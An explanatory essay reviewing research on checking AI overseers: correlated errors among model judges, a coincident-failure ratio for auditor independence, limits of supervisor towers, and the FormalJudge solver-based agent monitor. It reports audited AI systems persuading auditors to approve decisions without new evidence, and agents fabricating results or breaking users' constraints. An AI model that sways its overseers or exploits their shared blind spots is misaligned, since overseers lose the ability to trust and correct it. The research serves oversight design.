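Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote didn't always select it. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right 99.6% of the time.

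These studies tested answers to questions, whereas an auditor looks for faults in someone else's work. Evidence about judging suggests the same conclusion, though. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites Goel and colleagues' finding that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble the judges' own.

According to the same paper, another monitor adds something exactly when it can tell apart two situations that all the existing monitors confuse. Suppose a math problem has 20 possible solutions, each combining a final answer from 0 to 9 with either valid or flawed reasoning. A judge who reads only the final answer can sort them into ten pairs, but can't tell which solution in each pair has valid reasoning. Ten more judges who read only final answers won't help, but one who reads only the reasoning will. The condition doesn't cover random mistakes, which repeated votes can still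 average out.

### Measuring independence

Ghanem argues that people should measure a checker's independence, because they can't tell it from an organization chart. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, requires an independent checker to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. A developer and a checker could meet all three conditions and still use the same AI model, or models trained on much of the same public data. Rules against financial ties, like those in the Illinois audit law, wouldn't reveal this overlap either.

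On this view, independence is a property of a pair of models, since a checker may be independent of one developer's model but make the same errors as another's. Suppose half of all programming tasks are easy and half are hard. A model that writes code makes no serious errors on the easy tasks and errs on 20% of the hard ones. A checking model catches every error on easy tasks but misses 40% on hard ones. On average, the writer errs on 10% of tasks, and the checker would miss 20% of errors if they were spread evenly over the tasks. Multiplying these rates suggests that 2% of tasks will end with an undetected error, but the true figure is 4% (half of 20% × 40%).

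The extra 2% is the covariance between the two models' weaknesses, which measures how much they tend to fail on the same tasks. Programs written by people also fail together. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Shared training data probably adds to the problem for AI models, because it can give them the same ideas of what correct code looks like. Of about 331,000 C programs written by nine AI models, at least 62% had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors.

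Ghanem proposes the coincident-failure ratio, which is the share of a model's own flaws that a checker misses, divided by the share it misses of flaws planted by someone else. For example, a checker that misses 40% of the model's own flaws and 20% of the planted ones has a ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means the checker is especially good at finding this model's errors.

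If the planted flaws are easier to spot than real ones, the ratio will be too high even for an independent checker. If the same model invents both kinds of flaw, the ratio could be close to 1 even though the checker shares all of that model's blind spots. The best source of planted flaws would be real flaws from many other developers, matched for difficulty.

The ratio could help an oversight body choose auditors for a particular model, but the result can't be assumed. Ghanem's central hypothesis is that models of the same origin fail together when they write, defend and attack software. Researchers have found related patterns when models judge one another and when several coding agents write the same program, but Ghanem says the claim about all three roles still needs direct measurement.

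Conventional program analyzers and formal proofs can restore some independence for the flaws they cover. A person can also help, but a person who reads the AI's verdict first is no longer independent.

### When the auditee explains itself

An overseer can also find a problem and then be persuaded to drop it. Rohit Krishnan tested this in an experiment he describes in a blog post, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, which has the same title as the 2022 survey of AI auditors.

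Krishnan created 150 cases about purchasing, requests for access, and the disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In each, an AI system had made a decision with some supporting evidence, but not enough to satisfy the policy. An AI auditor gave a first verdict in private. In most versions, the audited system could then reply before the auditor gave a final verdict. Krishnan counted how often the auditor began with doubts, received no new evidence, and approved the decision anyway.

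The auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases when the audited system couldn't reply. When the system could reply, its explanations led the auditor to wrongly approve 12% of cases. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced this to 4%. The remaining failures all concerned the disclosure of model weaknesses, where the auditor had to judge whether a problem mattered.

The experiment is small. If the true rate without a reply were also 12%, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing no wrong approvals in 25 cases. If the other groups were about the same size, 12% and 4% would be only three cases and one case. The exact percentages mean little, but the result is plausible and worth repeating with more cases and current models.

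The proposed oversight plan for frontier AI lets companies respond to an auditor's preliminary conclusions. Krishnan considers a rule that would keep this right without letting persuasive wording substitute for evidence. An auditor who had objected that a requirement was unmet could approve the decision only if new evidence met the requirement, or if the auditor dropped the requirement and explained why. He thinks the rule may be too strict, since a good argument can change the meaning of old evidence. A human reviewer could check only the cases where a verdict changed without new evidence, which would leave room for good arguments and take little time.

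### A theorem about towers of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no chain of AI supervisors can provide a proof that an AI overseer is reliable. Such a proof would be useful if experiments can't show reliability.

The argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A perfect safety checker could do this. To find out whether some program X stops, a person could write a new program that runs X in a sealed simulation and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe if and only if X stops, so checking its safety would settle the question. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what programs do, as opposed to how they are written.

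Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to AI systems that change their own code. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. The same result applies to each supervisor in a tower of AI systems, where each system supervises the one below it, if every supervisor can also change itself. A new supervisor at the top would also need to be certified, so any finite tower has an uncertified top level, and an infinite tower has no level that an algorithm can certify.

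The theorem resembles the regress of auditors but rests on more specific assumptions. It assumes that a supervisor must be able to represent everything the supervised system could do, and so must be an equally general AI. It also assumes that supervisors may modify themselves in ways that destroy the property people care about, and that two systems that behave identically now will still do so after modifying themselves. Real systems may violate the last assumption, since two AI models with different weights can give the same answers and then respond differently to the same further training.

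### All programs and one program

The main problem with the theorem is that Gumbau Mezquita's proof depends on an invalid inference. Even if no method can certify every self-modifying supervisor, it doesn't follow that nobody can certify a particular one. Similarly, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop, but anyone can tell that a program that only prints "hello" once will stop.

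A checker can also be useful without answering every question. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that can correctly decide whether any given program is safe, but it allows one that approves only programs it can prove safe and says "don't know" about the rest. This would leave some safe programs unapproved, but a regulator might well accept that.

A supervisor also doesn't have to be as general as the system it supervises. It can require the system to supply a proof that an action is safe and then check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement and objects that it would block safe actions whose proofs are too complex. That is a real drawback, but the arrangement doesn't require an endless series of supervisors.

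People can also forbid an overseer to change itself. For example, a company could freeze it and test each new version before using it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that certification can last for a system whose behavior has stopped changing, but calls any such system narrow AI. That definition would include a frozen copy of the world's most capable model, which most people wouldn't call narrow.

He also accepts that people can in principle check a fixed, finite system by searching through everything it could do. But a chatbot that reads just 100 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible inputs, so nobody will ever test them all. Mathematical proofs can sometimes cover an enormous number of cases at once, and engineers have proved important properties of the operating-system kernel seL4 this way. However, they designed seL4 with proof in mind, and nobody designs large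 AI models like that.

Rice's theorem is a good reason to doubt anyone who offers a universal safety certifier for self-modifying AI. It doesn't show that every arrangement of AI overseers must fail. If a company stacks up models that nobody has checked, the top one will be unchecked, but that is obvious without the theorem.

### A finite chain can still lack support

Showing that a chain of overseers ends, as Ruan hopes to do, wouldn't be enough either. In the example of the 20 math solutions, the judge who reads only final answers sorts them into ten pairs. A second judge, who reads both the answers and the reasoning, can tell all 20 apart. No judge could draw finer distinctions, so the chain of ever sharper judges ends after two. But the first judge still can't tell whether the second is right about the reasoning. In the terms of *What Lies Beyond Perception*, the chain is finite but ungrounded.

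This argument is more modest than the theorem about towers, but it is better because it doesn't depend on self-modification or infinite possibilities. It also applies when people supervise experts, as when a hospital manager can see that two surgeons disagree but can't tell who is right.

The paper assumes that anyone who evaluates an overseer is also a limited observer, so there is no neutral standard. But an observer can sometimes create one. A person who can't taste the difference between two wines can still test someone who claims they can by pouring the glasses and keeping a hidden list of which is which. Planted faults can test an overseer in the same way, but only on problems that somebody thought to plant.

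### Where particular chains end

In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) approaches the regress practically, asking what ends each particular chain of verification rather than who verifies the verifier in general. Yin gives three kinds of ending: a proof checker, a definition and an agreed standard.

| Question | What ends the chain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does each step of this proof follow? | A proof checker | Whether the theorem says what people wanted to know |
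| Are these all the solutions to the equation? | The definition of a solution, which a solver can apply | Whether it is the right equation |
| Is this part one meter long? | The agreed definition of the meter | Whether the part should be one meter long |

A definition or standard can end a chain of checks because people have decided what the words mean. For example, no further inspection could show that the meter is the wrong length. This only partly resolves the worry about neutral observers, since someone still has to read the ruler correctly.

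Yin places verification by another AI model at the bottom of a scale of verification, alongside a model's assertion that its own work is correct. This is because the second model's errors may have the same causes as those of the model under test, even though its answer comes from outside that model.

The kind of check also matters. In one of Yin's tests, an AI system gave 2 as the answer to a math problem whose correct answers were 0 and 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that it worked, but this check could not reveal the missing 0. A solver that compared the complete sets of answers could detect the omission. Auditors who confirm each claim in a company's report can likewise miss a risk that the report leaves out.

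Ending the chain of oversight with a reliable checker doesn't guarantee a good system. Yin built a math system in which an AI model split each problem into parts and conventional software checked the parts. The software passed all 42 of its own tests. On 20 problems, the whole system got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, while the AI model alone got all 20 right every time. The model had sometimes given the software the wrong parts to check. The problems were too easy to test whether checking helps with hard ones, but the results show that a reliable checker can make results worse if it checks the wrong thing.

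Yin argues that checks on facts about the open world, such as medical diagnoses, can compare an answer with evidence but can't show that nothing is missing. The same limit applies to many questions about AI safety, including whether a model is safe to release.

### FormalJudge and the meaning of a rule

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for overseeing AI agents that leaves the final check to a solver, a conventional program for logic problems. A language model first turns a user's instructions into precise rules and extracts the relevant facts from a record of what the agent did. The solver then determines whether the facts satisfy the rules. It uses only those facts and rules, so an agent's persuasive explanation can't sway it directly.

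In their example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and says that, if the trip involves a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight arriving on March 16 and a $300 hotel stay starting on March 15. The $750 total is within budget, but the hotel stay starts a day early. The solver rejects the booking, while a language model judging the whole trip at once might miss the mismatch.

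Zhou and colleagues tested the system on three sets of tasks with seven AI agents. The table shows average accuracy across the agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the underlying judge in each case.

| Tasks | Judge alone | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe use of tools | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Following users' requirements | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Detecting fabricated results | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

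FormalJudge also helped small models oversee larger ones. With agents from the Qwen family, the accuracy of ordinary AI judges fell from 78–85% with the smallest agents to 62–71% with the largest. FormalJudge stayed above 90%, even when the judge had about a tenth as many parameters as the agent. This is better than the success rates in the four oversight games would suggest, although the tasks and scoring are too different for a direct comparison.

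Zhou and colleagues determined the correct verdicts by a majority vote of three AI models, one of which was also the judge in the table. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with a panel of AI models, which often share mistakes. A sample of verdicts from people who had read the agents' records would show how much this matters.

Zhou and colleagues report that most of the remaining errors occur when the language model turns instructions into rules or extracts facts. Yin found the same pattern in a system for checking math, where a proof checker confirmed each proof but an AI model had written the statements to be proved. The solver is reliable, so the remaining doubt is whether the rules match what the user meant.

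The Paris example shows how easily this can go wrong. The user wanted the hotel stay to start on the day of arrival, but the formal rule in the paper requires it to start on that day *or later*. A solver that applies this rule perfectly would correctly reject a stay starting on March 15, but would also approve one starting on March 20, leaving the traveler without a room for four nights.

Better feedback to the agent can't fix a badly written rule. When Zhou and colleagues told an agent exactly which formal rules it had broken and let it try again, its safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds, but an agent would learn to satisfy a bad rule just as efficiently.

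People can check the rules more easily than they can read everything an agent does. Ghanem argues that they should keep authority over the specification, since every mechanical check depends on it. A rule about hotel dates is one line long, and the person who gave the instruction knows what they meant. Trying the rule on bookings that start a day early, on time and a day late would have exposed the mistake before any agent booked a trip.
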